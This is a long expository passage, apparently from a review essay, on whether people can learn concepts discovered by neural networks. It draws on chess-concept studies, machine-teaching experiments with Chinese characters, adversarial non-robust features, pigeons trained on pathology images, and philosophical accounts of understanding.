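Other researchers have mostly extended the search for concepts. AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, but *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) applies the same comparison of better and worse lines to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) looks for human concepts in a network that plays standard chess at grandmaster level but struggles with Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. It points out that the AlphaZero study covered only standard positions. Chess960 puzzles would be a demanding test of whether a grandmaster had learned a general idea.

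No one seems to have published a repeat of the human experiment as of October 2026, although *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) cites the study as a source on machine concepts that can be transferred to people. A repeat would not need access to AlphaZero, because Schut and colleagues published all the prototypes they used with the grandmasters. Other strong players could study these prototypes and be compared with a control group.

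In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) address the lack of words by having a language model propose motifs, such as having two bishops against one, and write each as a short program that returns true or false for any position. Their method, BinProp, keeps a motif if it is true more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. To explain why the chess program Stockfish rates one move above another, BinProp picks motifs that tend to hold after the higher-rated move and not after the other. The researchers also used BinProp to find motifs in Go, draughts and shogi.

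They test each motif on 24 unseen positions. Eight come after the better move and keep its advantage, eight come after the worse move, and eight come after the better move but lose the advantage through a later mistake. The motif should be true only for the first eight, and its score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups. The best language model averaged 3.1% when simply asked for motifs and 29.6% with BinProp, which is still below the average of about 35% expected from tossing a coin for each position. Most of the motifs therefore fail on at least one kind of position, often because they are also true of similar boards where the advantage is gone.

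Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the two methods and preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the overall preference could be due to chance. Press and Golubev say that their score does not measure whether a motif matches the engine's reasoning. A master who learned these motifs might play better without having learned anything that Stockfish uses.

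## When learners fail: an unlearnable concept or poor teaching

A failed teaching experiment shows only that those learners did not learn the concept from that teacher with that amount of training. If the four grandmasters had solved no more puzzles after their lesson than before it, that would not have shown that AlphaZero's concepts are beyond human players. Other players might have learned them, or the same four might have needed a week with the solutions instead of an hour. A success is more informative, because if one group sorts new cases well above chance after one lesson, and controls rule out other explanations, then people can learn the concept.

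### A failure that better teaching reversed

In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, EXPLAIN, the algorithm that adds highlights to its feedback, at first failed to teach people to tell apart three handwritten Chinese characters, Grass, Mound and Stem. People it taught sorted 46.35% of new examples correctly, compared with 47.05% for people who saw random images without highlights. Guessing would give 33%.

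Another group saw random images with highlights and scored 58.90%. With the same kind of feedback, EXPLAIN's choice of images therefore lowered scores by 12.5 points, or about three standard errors if individual scores had a standard deviation of 18 points. The unusual fourth image may partly explain the drop. It looked very different from the third, although both showed the same character, and learners finished the session worse at recognising Grass. People in the random groups each saw a different sequence, so no single image could mislead a whole group.

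The researchers suspected that EXPLAIN's measure of similarity, which came from a neural network, did not match people's. They showed 51 workers grids of 24 characters and asked them to group the ones that looked alike, without telling them the categories. If a worker put images A and B in one group and C in another, the researchers took this to mean that A is more like B than like C. A program used 414,160 such comparisons to place all the images in a five-dimensional feature space. EXPLAIN then used this space to choose new images.

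The researchers also inspected all 717 highlights by hand and judged 589 good. A bad highlight now doubled an image's score, a far heavier penalty than a blurred highlight had carried before. With both changes, people taught by EXPLAIN averaged 65.44%.

| | Network's feature space | People's feature space |
|---|---|---|
| STRICT, name only | 51.91% | 53.06% |
| EXPLAIN, highlights rated automatically | 46.35% | Not tested |
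| EXPLAIN, highlights rated by hand | Not tested | 65.44% |

The 19-point gain could come from the new feature space, the hand ratings or both, because they were introduced together. STRICT gained only one point from the new feature space, which suggests that the hand ratings mattered more. But EXPLAIN had more to gain from a better feature space, because it also uses the space to avoid unusual images and STRICT does not. Testing the two missing combinations would show which change helped.

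The answer matters for teaching a concept that nobody understands. Workers can group images by appearance without knowing the categories, although their groups won't reflect a feature they haven't noticed. But to rate the highlights, the researchers had to know which strokes distinguish the characters, and nobody could rate highlights this way for a feature that only a network has learned.

People could learn more than even the repaired lesson taught them. In Wang's later experiments, people taught with MaxGrad averaged 81.9% on the characters.

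### Causes of failure and how to check for them

A mismatch between the teacher's feature space and the learner's is only one possible cause of failure.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher measures similarity differently from the learner | Use people's own groupings, or random images | Scores rise |
| The learner never considers the right rule | Describe the rule or point to the feature | Scores jump after the hint |
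| The category has several typical looks | Tell learners this, and score each type separately | Learners recognise one type and miss the others |
| Too few training images | Train for longer, with tests along the way | Accuracy is still rising when the usual lesson ends |
| Low effort | Mix in images that anyone can classify | People also get the easy images wrong |
| The signal is too faint to see | Exaggerate it, then reduce it gradually | People succeed only with the exaggerated version |
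| The cue has to be added up over the whole image | Show people the total | People succeed only when they see the total |

Before concluding that a concept is unlearnable, an experimenter should also check that the lesson can teach by using the same procedure to teach similar people a concept they can certainly learn. The model should recognise this positive control about as accurately as the target concept. If it scores 95% on the control and 75% on the target, people may do worse on the target only because its images are less clear or its labels less reliable.

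One way to match a model's accuracy exactly is to plant a cue. Suppose a model sorts two kinds of retinal photograph with 85% accuracy. The experimenter could take photographs of one kind, divide them at random into Class A and Class B, and add a small visible mark to 85% of Class A and 15% of Class B. Someone who relied on the mark would also be right 85% of the time.

If people then reach 80% on the marked photographs and 51% on the real categories, low effort and a confusing procedure are unlikely to explain the failure. If they reach only 55% on the marked photographs, the lesson was too weak to reveal much about the real categories. This can easily happen with short lessons, since some learners failed to learn even the simple rule about wavy lines that Baer and colleagues taught.

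A positive control cannot rule out a problem that affects only the target, such as a feature space that represents the marks well but the real cue badly. Trying several very different teachers helps, because they are less likely to fail for the same reason. For example, MaxGrad picks hard images, while Talbot and colleagues used easy, exaggerated ones.

In a teaching experiment, some checks for carelessness can also exclude people who tried to learn and failed. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, asked people to categorise ambiguous pictures of familiar things, such as lions and race cars. They looked for four signs of carelessness: answers in under a second, errors on five easy images, different answers when an image appeared again, and more than five identical answers in a row. They excluded 4 of 64 participants.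 But someone who tries hard and fails to learn a new category will also answer inconsistently when images repeat, so the easy images are a safer check.

People may also miss a cue because they prefer a different one. *Feature blindness* describes a way to distinguish this from an inability to learn the cue. In its earlier experiments, a visible feature, such as the location or size of a patch, competed with the overall shape. A later experiment removed the useful shape, so only the feature indicated the category. If people still fail without a competing cue, they probably have a more basic difficulty with the feature. In photographs, an experimenter could crop out or blur the competing cue.

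When somebody can name the cue, teaching it directly is the quickest way to find out whether people have overlooked a rule they could use. This worked for chick sexing and for judging sex from the retina, and it might have helped with the leaves that Johns and colleagues used.

Adding up a cue over a whole image is difficult for a different reason. Suppose 100 patches are each slightly brighter in Class A than in Class B, by 0.2 standard deviations on average, and vary independently. Someone who adds up the brightness of *n* patches will be right with probability

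Φ(0.1 × √*n*)

where Φ converts standard deviations on a normal curve into a proportion. This gives 54% for one patch, 58% for four and 84% for all 100. A network can easily add up all 100, but a person who watches a few will hardly beat guessing. Increasing the contrast would not help, because it would magnify the random variation as much as the signal. Showing each image's average brightness would.

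Hanson, Caglar and Hanson (2018), in *Attentional Bias in Human Category Learning*, note that people find categories harder to learn when they have to combine all the relevant features than when they can attend to a few. A simple neural network learns both kinds equally easily. A network's concept may therefore be hard for people to learn even if they can see every part of it.

### How much a failure should count

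Bayes' rule can show how much a failed lesson should lower an experimenter's confidence that people can learn the concept. Suppose she starts at 50%. Her teaching method has a 60% chance of succeeding if the concept is learnable, and a 5% chance of a false success if it is not. After one failure,

P(learnable | failure) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30

The probability of three independent failures is 0.4³ = 0.064 if the concept is learnable and 0.95³ = 0.857 if it is not. Three failures therefore lower the probability that the concept is learnable from 0.50 to 0.07, whereas a single success would have raised it to 0.92. A success multiplies the odds by 12 and a failure divides them by about 2.4, so it takes about three failures to cancel one success.

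The result depends heavily on the method's 60% chance of success. If a 20-image lesson would teach a learnable concept only 20% of the time, one failure lowers the probability that the concept is learnable only slightly, to 0.46. A positive control is useful because a lesson that fails to teach an easy concept probably has a low chance of teaching a hard one.

Failures count for less when they may have the same cause. Suppose three methods use the same feature space, and there is a 30% chance that it is so unlike the learners' own that all three fail. Otherwise, each method has an 86% chance of revealing a learnable concept, which keeps its overall chance at 60%. If the concept is learnable, the probability of three failures is now

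0.3 + 0.7 × 0.143³ ≈ 0.302

instead of 0.064. After all three fail, the probability that people can learn the concept is 0.26, so the second and third failures have added very little to the first. The same problem arises if every method uses 20 images or recruits the same kind of crowdworker.

Trying more methods also raises the chance of a false success. With three independent methods, each tested at the 5% significance level, an unlearnable concept has a 14% chance of appearing learnable at least once. The experimenter should therefore repeat any successful method with new learners.

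### Patterns too faint to see

If there are network concepts that people can't learn by sight, the most likely ones are the faint patterns behind adversarial examples, images altered almost invisibly so that a network misclassifies them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such changes can work by altering patterns that do help predict the category.

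They define a feature as a function *f* that gives each image *x* a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The label *y* is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does after the most harmful small change δ to each image:

useful: average of *y f*(*x*) > 0

robust: average of the lowest possible *y f*(*x* + δ) > 0

Suppose the average of *y f*(*x*) is 0.8 for ear shape, and a small change can lower it by at most 0.1. The average stays at 0.7 or above, so ear shape is robust. If the average is 0.2 for a faint texture and a small change can lower it by 0.5, it can fall to −0.3, so the texture is useful but not robust.

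Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features are enough to recognise a category. They gave each training photograph a random new label, then changed the photograph very slightly until a network classified it under that label. A photograph labelled "cat" might still look like a dog to a person. A second network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection covering ten kinds of object, compared with 95.3% after normal training. On a simplified version of ImageNet, a larger collection, the scores were 87.9% and 96.6%.

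One objection is that the changes may have made the visible features match the new labels slightly better. Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up by Goh, which found that this could explain a small amount of the accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version in which they changed the labels by a fixed rule, so that every dog might be labeled a cat. The visible features then pointed to the wrong answer on the test, but the second network still scored 43.7% and 64.4%. A person who studied those images would presumably learn to call dogs cats.

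Medical images contain similar patterns. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random-label test on five medical collections. Networks trained only on the faint patterns scored 59.24% on tissue slides (guessing would give 11%) and 81.62% on pneumonia X-rays (guessing would give 50%). The images were only 32 pixels wide, and the researchers did not test whether doctors could see the patterns.

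They also trained networks to rely mainly on robust features. On the tissue slides, accuracy fell from 88.55% to 76.08%, so the robust network kept about 84% of the margin above chance. If people learned nothing about these tissue categories, the faint patterns would not fully explain it, because a network can achieve most of its accuracy without them. The patterns people miss may also be less useful in practice. On slides altered by blurring, noise and similar changes, the robust network scored 45.78% and the ordinary one 24.89%.

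Some adversarial examples contain nothing to learn about the category. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of a single trained network. An experimenter teaching people a model's answers could train a second network independently and check whether it gives the same answers. If it doesn't, the answers people fail to learn may be an accident of the first network's training.

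### What people can make out

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people might miss a predictive pattern because their eyesight is not sharp enough, or because they cannot take in fine detail spread over a whole image. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of these patterns are entangled with robust features, which would make them less alien than they look and easier to interpret.

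Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could guess a network's answers to images designed to fool it. Shown 48 odd patterns that a network confidently labelled as objects, people chose the network's label over a random alternative 74% of the time. In another experiment, people matched eight labels to eight images that looked like television static, and became more accurate as they went on. Zhou and Firestone suggest that practice helped, but people could also have ruled out images they had already used, because all eight stayed on the screen.

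Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that how often people chose the network's label for an image depended heavily on the other labels offered. When all four labels shared an obvious feature with the image, such as an orange curve, people picked the network's label 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With random alternatives, they picked it 49.8% of the time. The researchers also made new static-like images on which people did no better than chance.

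These images were visibly strange, unlike the nearly invisible changes that Ilyas and colleagues used. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could decipher the best-known example of a nearly invisible change, in which added noise makes a network label a panda as a gibbon. Such a change is often too small to alter any pixel on a monitor, so a person would have nothing to see.

People do respond to some very small changes in images. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered copies of the same photograph and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. The photograph might show an omelette, with one copy altered to make networks favour "cat" and the other to make them favour something else. Even when no colour value changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, people chose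 the copy altered towards the category they were asked about on 52% of trials. A network that had not been used to make the alterations chose that copy on 85.3% of trials.

The 52% result is reliably above chance because hundreds of people took part. Having an 80% chance of detecting such a small effect in one person would take about 4,900 answers, so an ordinary 40-image test could easily miss it. Larger changes had a stronger effect.

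Dujmović and colleagues argue that poor eyesight cannot be the main reason people disagree with networks. The same program produced some images that people could match to the network's label and others they could not. Networks also make mistakes when an object changes colour or pose, and people can plainly see those changes. If people see a feature but ignore it, feedback or instruction might teach them to use it.

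Researchers can use robust networks to study disagreements that do not depend on faint patterns. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), people were better at recognising images generated to preserve a robust network's response than images generated to preserve an ordinary network's response. But Reznik and colleagues found that robust networks' category boundaries still differ from people's. They generated 1,008 images that two robust networks labelled differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels.

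On images designed to make two networks disagree, each of the four networks matched people's choices 48.6–51.3% of the time. The average had to be near 50% because every choice matched one network in the pair and contradicted the other, so it is more informative that none of the four consistently agreed with people. Seventeen other robust networks that weren't used to make the images agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. People classified the images without being taught how a network classifies them, so these differences don't show that people could not learn a network's boundary from feedback.

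None of these studies tried to teach people the faint patterns. An experimenter could start by showing the changes that push a network towards each of two categories, alone on a grey background and at 16 times their normal strength, so that a change of 2 brightness levels became 32. People would get several hundred trials with feedback as the strength gradually fell, while a control group trained on planted patterns that were just as fine and faint. If people learned the network's patterns but lost them below a certain strength, the limit would be their eyesight, and they could still use the patterns with an instrument that amplified them. If the control group learned the planted patterns but the other group never learned the network's at any strength, this would be much stronger evidence of an unlearnable concept than a failed lesson with ordinary photographs.

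## When learners succeed: what they have and have not understood

A learner who does well on new images may have picked up a reliable way of sorting them and nothing more. There are four things she could have achieved, and each needs its own test:

1. She sorts new cases correctly.
2. She sorts them as the model does, including the ones it gets wrong.
3. She uses the same cue as the model.
4. She can say what the cue is and why it works.

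Learners may be able to predict a model's labels before they know its rule, or the other way round. If a model tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, someone who recognises the animals can predict its labels without knowing that it relies on snow. Someone else may be able to state the rule about snow but apply it badly.

### High scores with the wrong cue

Suppose a model distinguishes viceroys from monarchs by the black line across the viceroy's wings, while a learner goes by the shade of orange. The two cues give the same answer on 90 of 100 photographs. If the experimenter counts the model's answers as correct, the learner scores 90% without looking at the line, but she scores zero on the ten conflict images, where the cues give different answers.

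| Learner | 90 images where the cues agree | 10 conflict images | All 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the line, never slips | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Uses the shade, never slips | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Uses the line, slips on one image in five | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Uses the shade, slips on one image in five | 80% | 20% | 74% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A careful learner who uses the wrong cue scores higher overall than a careless one who uses the right cue, so overall accuracy can rank them in the wrong order. If both make careless mistakes equally often, their overall scores differ by only six points, but their scores on the conflict images differ by 60.

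A test of 40 randomly chosen photographs would contain only about four conflict images, too few to tell much about one person, so the experimenter should add more conflict images and score them separately.

To find conflict images, the experimenter needs a rival cue. When nobody can name the model's cue, she can write a program that sorts images by something simple, such as average colour, and pick the ones it labels differently from the model. Learners who give the model's labels to those images aren't relying on average colour, but they may be using another cue that nobody thought to test.

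### Tests that go beyond accuracy

Researchers have used several other tests, though often with a human expert in place of the model.

| Test | What it helps to establish | An experiment that used it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict images | Which of two cues learners follow | Colin and colleagues, with animals and backgrounds |
| Predicting the model's mistakes | Whether learners sort as the model does | Yang and colleagues |
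| Agreement on errors | Whether learners and model find the same images hard | Biederman and Shiffrar, with professional chick sexers as the standard |
| Edited images | Whether a particular cue affects the answer | Sha and colleagues, who cut tumours out of X-rays |
| New cameras or populations | Whether the cue still works elsewhere | L'Imperio and colleagues, with slides from another hospital |
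| A written rule given to a second learner | Whether the words contain the cue | Biederman and Shiffrar, with a rule the researchers wrote |

Agreement on errors is useful because it doesn't require anyone to name a cue. But Geirhos and colleagues point out that making the same errors is necessary but not sufficient for two observers to share a strategy. Their example is Quicksort and Mergesort, computer programs that sort lists by different steps but always produce the same result. Similarly, the grandmasters' scores alone can't show that they used the model's strategy.

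Even a learner who uses exactly the model's cue may have a modest kappa, the measure of agreement beyond what two observers' accuracies predict. Suppose the model is right on 90% of images, and the learner follows its cue but slips at random on one image in five. She then agrees with the model on 80% of images. Her own accuracy is 74%, because some of her slips correct the model's errors. Independent observers with these accuracies would agree on 0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.26 = 69.2% of images, so

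kappa = (0.800 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692) ≈ 0.35

Some images are also hard for everyone, perhaps because they are blurred, and this raises kappa whatever cues people use. Geirhos and colleagues found that people shared errors with each other well beyond chance without common training. An experimenter should therefore compare learners taught with the model's labels to learners taught with the true ones. If there are more than two categories, she should also check whether learners give the model's wrong answer. The version of kappa that Geirhos and colleagues use is based only on whether each answer is right, so two observers who mistake a cat for different animals count as agreeing.

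Editing an image tests more directly which cue a learner uses. If an experimenter paints the black line onto a monarch, a learner who uses the line should change her answer, and a learner who uses the shade should not. The experimenter should also run the edited picture through the model to confirm that its answer changes. Painting a mark of similar size elsewhere on the wing would show whether people were just reacting to something odd.

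Testing learners on images from another hospital can reveal a misleading cue that nobody suspected. Suppose the brightness of a scan agrees with the real sign of disease on 90% of images at one hospital and 50% at another. A learner who relies on brightness alone will see her accuracy fall from 90% to 50% at the second hospital. Accuracy can also fall because the second hospital's images are harder, so the experimenter needs scores from people who trained there for comparison.

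Researchers can give a learner's written rule to someone who has never seen the lesson. If that person sorts conflict images correctly, and others without the rule do not, the rule describes the cue. A failure is harder to interpret, because the learner may have described the cue badly or the reader may have misapplied the description.

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, separately scored people's success, their agreement with a machine and their ability to state its strategy. In their planning game, players chose ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the most valuable links. In five minutes, a program could train on 1,000 networks and a person on about six.

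The 1,155 participants belonged to 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs. People in later generations picked a player from the previous generation, watched and copied that player's moves, then recorded their own for the next generation. Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the best strategy. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people were still using it in the last generation, although the programs had played only in the first.

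People in the later generations of the mixed populations earned more points and chose the program's next move more often than people in the all-human ones. About 30–50% of them in each generation wrote that they deliberately accepted losses. Some of the rest had not learned the strategy, so we can't assume that they all used it without being able to describe it. Brinkmann and colleagues didn't pass the written strategies on, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone could have learned from the descriptions alone.

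Nobody could score more than 2,000 points in the game without accepting early losses, so a higher score showed that the player had used that strategy. When people sort photographs instead, an experimenter has to choose the test images carefully to find out what strategy they are using.

### What pigeons learned from breast tissue

An animal that can't follow an explanation is a good test of the claim that accuracy shows understanding. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology* (2015), Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues trained pigeons to tell benign from malignant breast tissue. Each bird saw a microscope image on a touchscreen, pecked it several times, and then pecked a blue or a yellow button. A correct choice earned food, and after a wrong choice the same image came back until the bird got it right.

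Each bird trained on 24 images at the lowest magnification, with 144 trials a day. Accuracy rose from 50% to about 85% in 15 days. After five more days with rotated and flipped versions, the researchers mixed in 24 images that the bird had never seen. They gave food for either answer on the new images, so the birds could not learn the right answers during the test. The birds then repeated the process at two higher magnifications.

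Other pigeons trained on tissue images that the researchers had converted to a single purplish hue, with brightness and contrast evened out. Two more groups trained on mammograms. One had to detect tiny specks of calcium, which can be a sign of cancer, and the other had to tell benign masses from malignant ones. The table gives the average accuracy of four birds for each task.

| Task | Training before the first test | Familiar images | New images |
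|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue in full colour | 20 days | 87% | 85% |
| Tissue in one hue | 20 days | About 85% | 70% |
| Calcium specks | 40 days | 83% | 69% |
| Masses | 80 days | 71% | 50% |

Two birds reached about 80% on the masses during training, but no bird did better than chance on new images. Over the next four days, the birds averaged 44% on new images. Levenson and colleagues conclude that the birds had memorised the pictures. Radiologists had scored about 80% on these masses, so the images contained usable information.

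The birds had clearly learned to sort new tissue images, but how they did it is less clear. The single-hue experiment shows that pigeons can learn without differences in colour, and the lower score on new images suggests that colour and brightness help. But that experiment used different birds, so it doesn't show which cues the first four had used. The researchers could have tested this by showing those four birds single-hue versions of new images.

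The birds' mistakes suggest that they relied partly on how crowded the tissue looked. The benign image they found hardest had densely packed cells, which can look like a sheet of cancer cells at low magnification. One of the malignant images they often got wrong had few cells and looked like some of the benign examples. These images worked like accidental conflict images. Levenson and colleagues noticed the pattern only after seeing the errors, so it needs testing on images chosen for that purpose.

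Levenson and colleagues' most striking result is an AUC of 0.99, which they got by adding up the four birds' votes on the single-hue images. Individual birds scored 0.73–0.85. The birds had already trained on all 48 of those images, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would classify new cases. The researchers also describe this figure as an accuracy of 99%, which is a different measure.

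A learner can classify new images accurately without understanding breast cancer, as the first four pigeons did. They had learned which button produced food when an image looked a certain way, but they had no way of knowing that the images showed tissue, that the crowded shapes were cells, or that the cells could kill someone. A medical student with the same score might know all of this, but we couldn't tell from the score.

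The score also would not show how far the skill extends. A pathologist had picked fairly straightforward examples, all from one medical centre. The birds did better than chance when they first saw a higher magnification, but the researchers did not test them on slides stained by another laboratory.

### Philosophical accounts of understanding

Philosophers disagree about what someone with only the pigeons' skill would lack. Strevens (2013) argues in *No Understanding without Explanation* that understanding why something happens means grasping a correct explanation of it. Believing the explanation isn't enough, because a student can memorise a formula without knowing why anyone needs it.

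In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) distinguishes grasping a property from having beliefs about it, and takes grasping to be the ability to recognise the property's instances. The more reliably someone can tell dogs from other animals, and the more kinds of dog she can recognise, the better she grasps what a dog is, even without a definition. This account seems to favour the view that a learner who sorts examples well has grasped the category, since a varied held-out test measures both accuracy and scope.

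Strevens adds two conditions for grasp that make the skill count for less. The first is that a person must be able to recognise the thing without help, although she may have learned how from a teacher. His example is the "scanners" whom physicists hired after the Second World War to look through photographs of particle collisions. A good scanner could reliably pick out protons while having almost no idea what a proton was. Strevens argues that this skill does not count as grasp because the scanner depended on others to produce the photographs.

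Strevens's other condition is that a person must recognise a property using the same knowledge and abilities that let her think about it. Chick sexers know what male and female mean, but they sort chicks by small physical differences that have little to do with how they acquired those ideas. Strevens therefore doubts that their skill improves their grasp of maleness much. By the same reasoning, an eye doctor who has learned to tell men's retinas from women's has not gained a better grasp of what a man is. She may have gained a good grasp of a visual pattern, if she thinks of it simply as the way those retinas look.

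Strevens holds that grasping the parts of an explanation is only a first step towards understanding why. He contrasts his view with that of the philosopher Alison Hills, who also gives credit for what people can do with the information, such as drawing further conclusions from it. Strevens replies that a child who has just learned the definition of a prime number knows exactly what primes are, even if all she can do is check whether a number is prime. He accepts that she has much more to understand about primes.

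*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, also treats understanding a thing as the ability to infer correctly what would happen if something about it changed. An experimenter could test for this ability by asking learners which change to a photograph would reverse the model's answer, then making the change and running the model. A learner who sorts well but can't answer such questions would lack this kind of understanding of the model.

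The most generous view of skilled sorting comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who calls such skills acts of understanding, not substitutes for it. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," he writes in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). A cyclist keeps her balance without knowing how, and people recognise a face without being able to list its distinguishing features. Polanyi puts diagnosing a disease and identifying a species in the same group. Students can read about the signs of a disease, but they have to practise under a teacher to learn to recognise it.

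Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A doctor attends to the disease while relying on the details that reveal it. If she attends to a detail by itself, it stops working as a clue and may look different. Studying the details can still deepen her understanding if she then puts them back together.

His account also covers teaching by example. A teacher who points at instances leaves the pupil to work out the rest by her own effort. If she succeeds, she has discovered something the teacher could not tell her. Machine teaching relies on the same effort when the teacher is a network and nobody can state its rule.

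If Polanyi is right, it is unfair to require learners to name the cue, because they may use it well but be unable to describe it, or describe the wrong one. In an experiment he cites, people saw nonsense syllables, some of which were followed by an electric shock. They soon began to expect the shock after the right syllables, but answered wrongly when asked which syllables these were. Edited images are therefore a better test of which cue someone uses than an interview is.

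### When skilled sorting is enough

The best argument for accepting accuracy without explanation is that doctors already do. Radiologists find cancers early enough to save patients' lives, although, as Alexander and colleagues note, nobody knows precisely which features they use. Requiring people to explain their judgments before anyone relies on them would disqualify some of the best diagnosticians. A patient whose scan leads to an early biopsy benefits even if the person who flagged it can't say what looked wrong, and the biopsy checks that person's judgment. Hatcheries similarly paid chick sexers for correct answers without requiring them to explain their methods.

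This argument works only while conditions stay the same. Somebody has to measure the learner's accuracy on the patients and equipment she will work with, and again if the hospital buys a new scanner. The argument is also much weaker where no biopsy or other test reveals mistakes, because a person who can't say what she is looking for has little chance of noticing that it has stopped working.

Being able to sort examples as the model does is not enough to check its reasoning, and agreeing closely with the model can even make a person worse at catching its mistakes. Suppose a model is wrong on 10 of 100 scans. A second reader who is also right 90% of the time, but whose errors are independent of the model's, will disagree with it on about nine of those ten. A reader who has learned the model's concept perfectly will repeat all ten mistakes.

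To catch the model's mistakes, a learner has to know what the model is responding to and judge whether it is a good reason. "The model calls it a wolf because of the snow" is a correct explanation of the model's answer, and anyone who knows that huskies also live in snow can see the problem. Someone who had learned to sort by snow without noticing would find the model's answers natural.

L'Imperio's pathologists could say exactly what they were looking for: tumour cells beside fat. To explain why this predicts an early death, they would need to know what contact with fat does to a tumour, and they couldn't learn that from labelled images alone.

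Still, a person who has learned to sort as the model does may be able to help researchers check the model. She could circle the part of each image that seems to decide her answer, as Heimer Carlson did for the chicks, and researchers could look for what the circled parts have in common. Polanyi's example of the shock syllables is a reason not to take her circles on trust, so the researchers would need to edit the circled feature and see whether her answers and the model's change.
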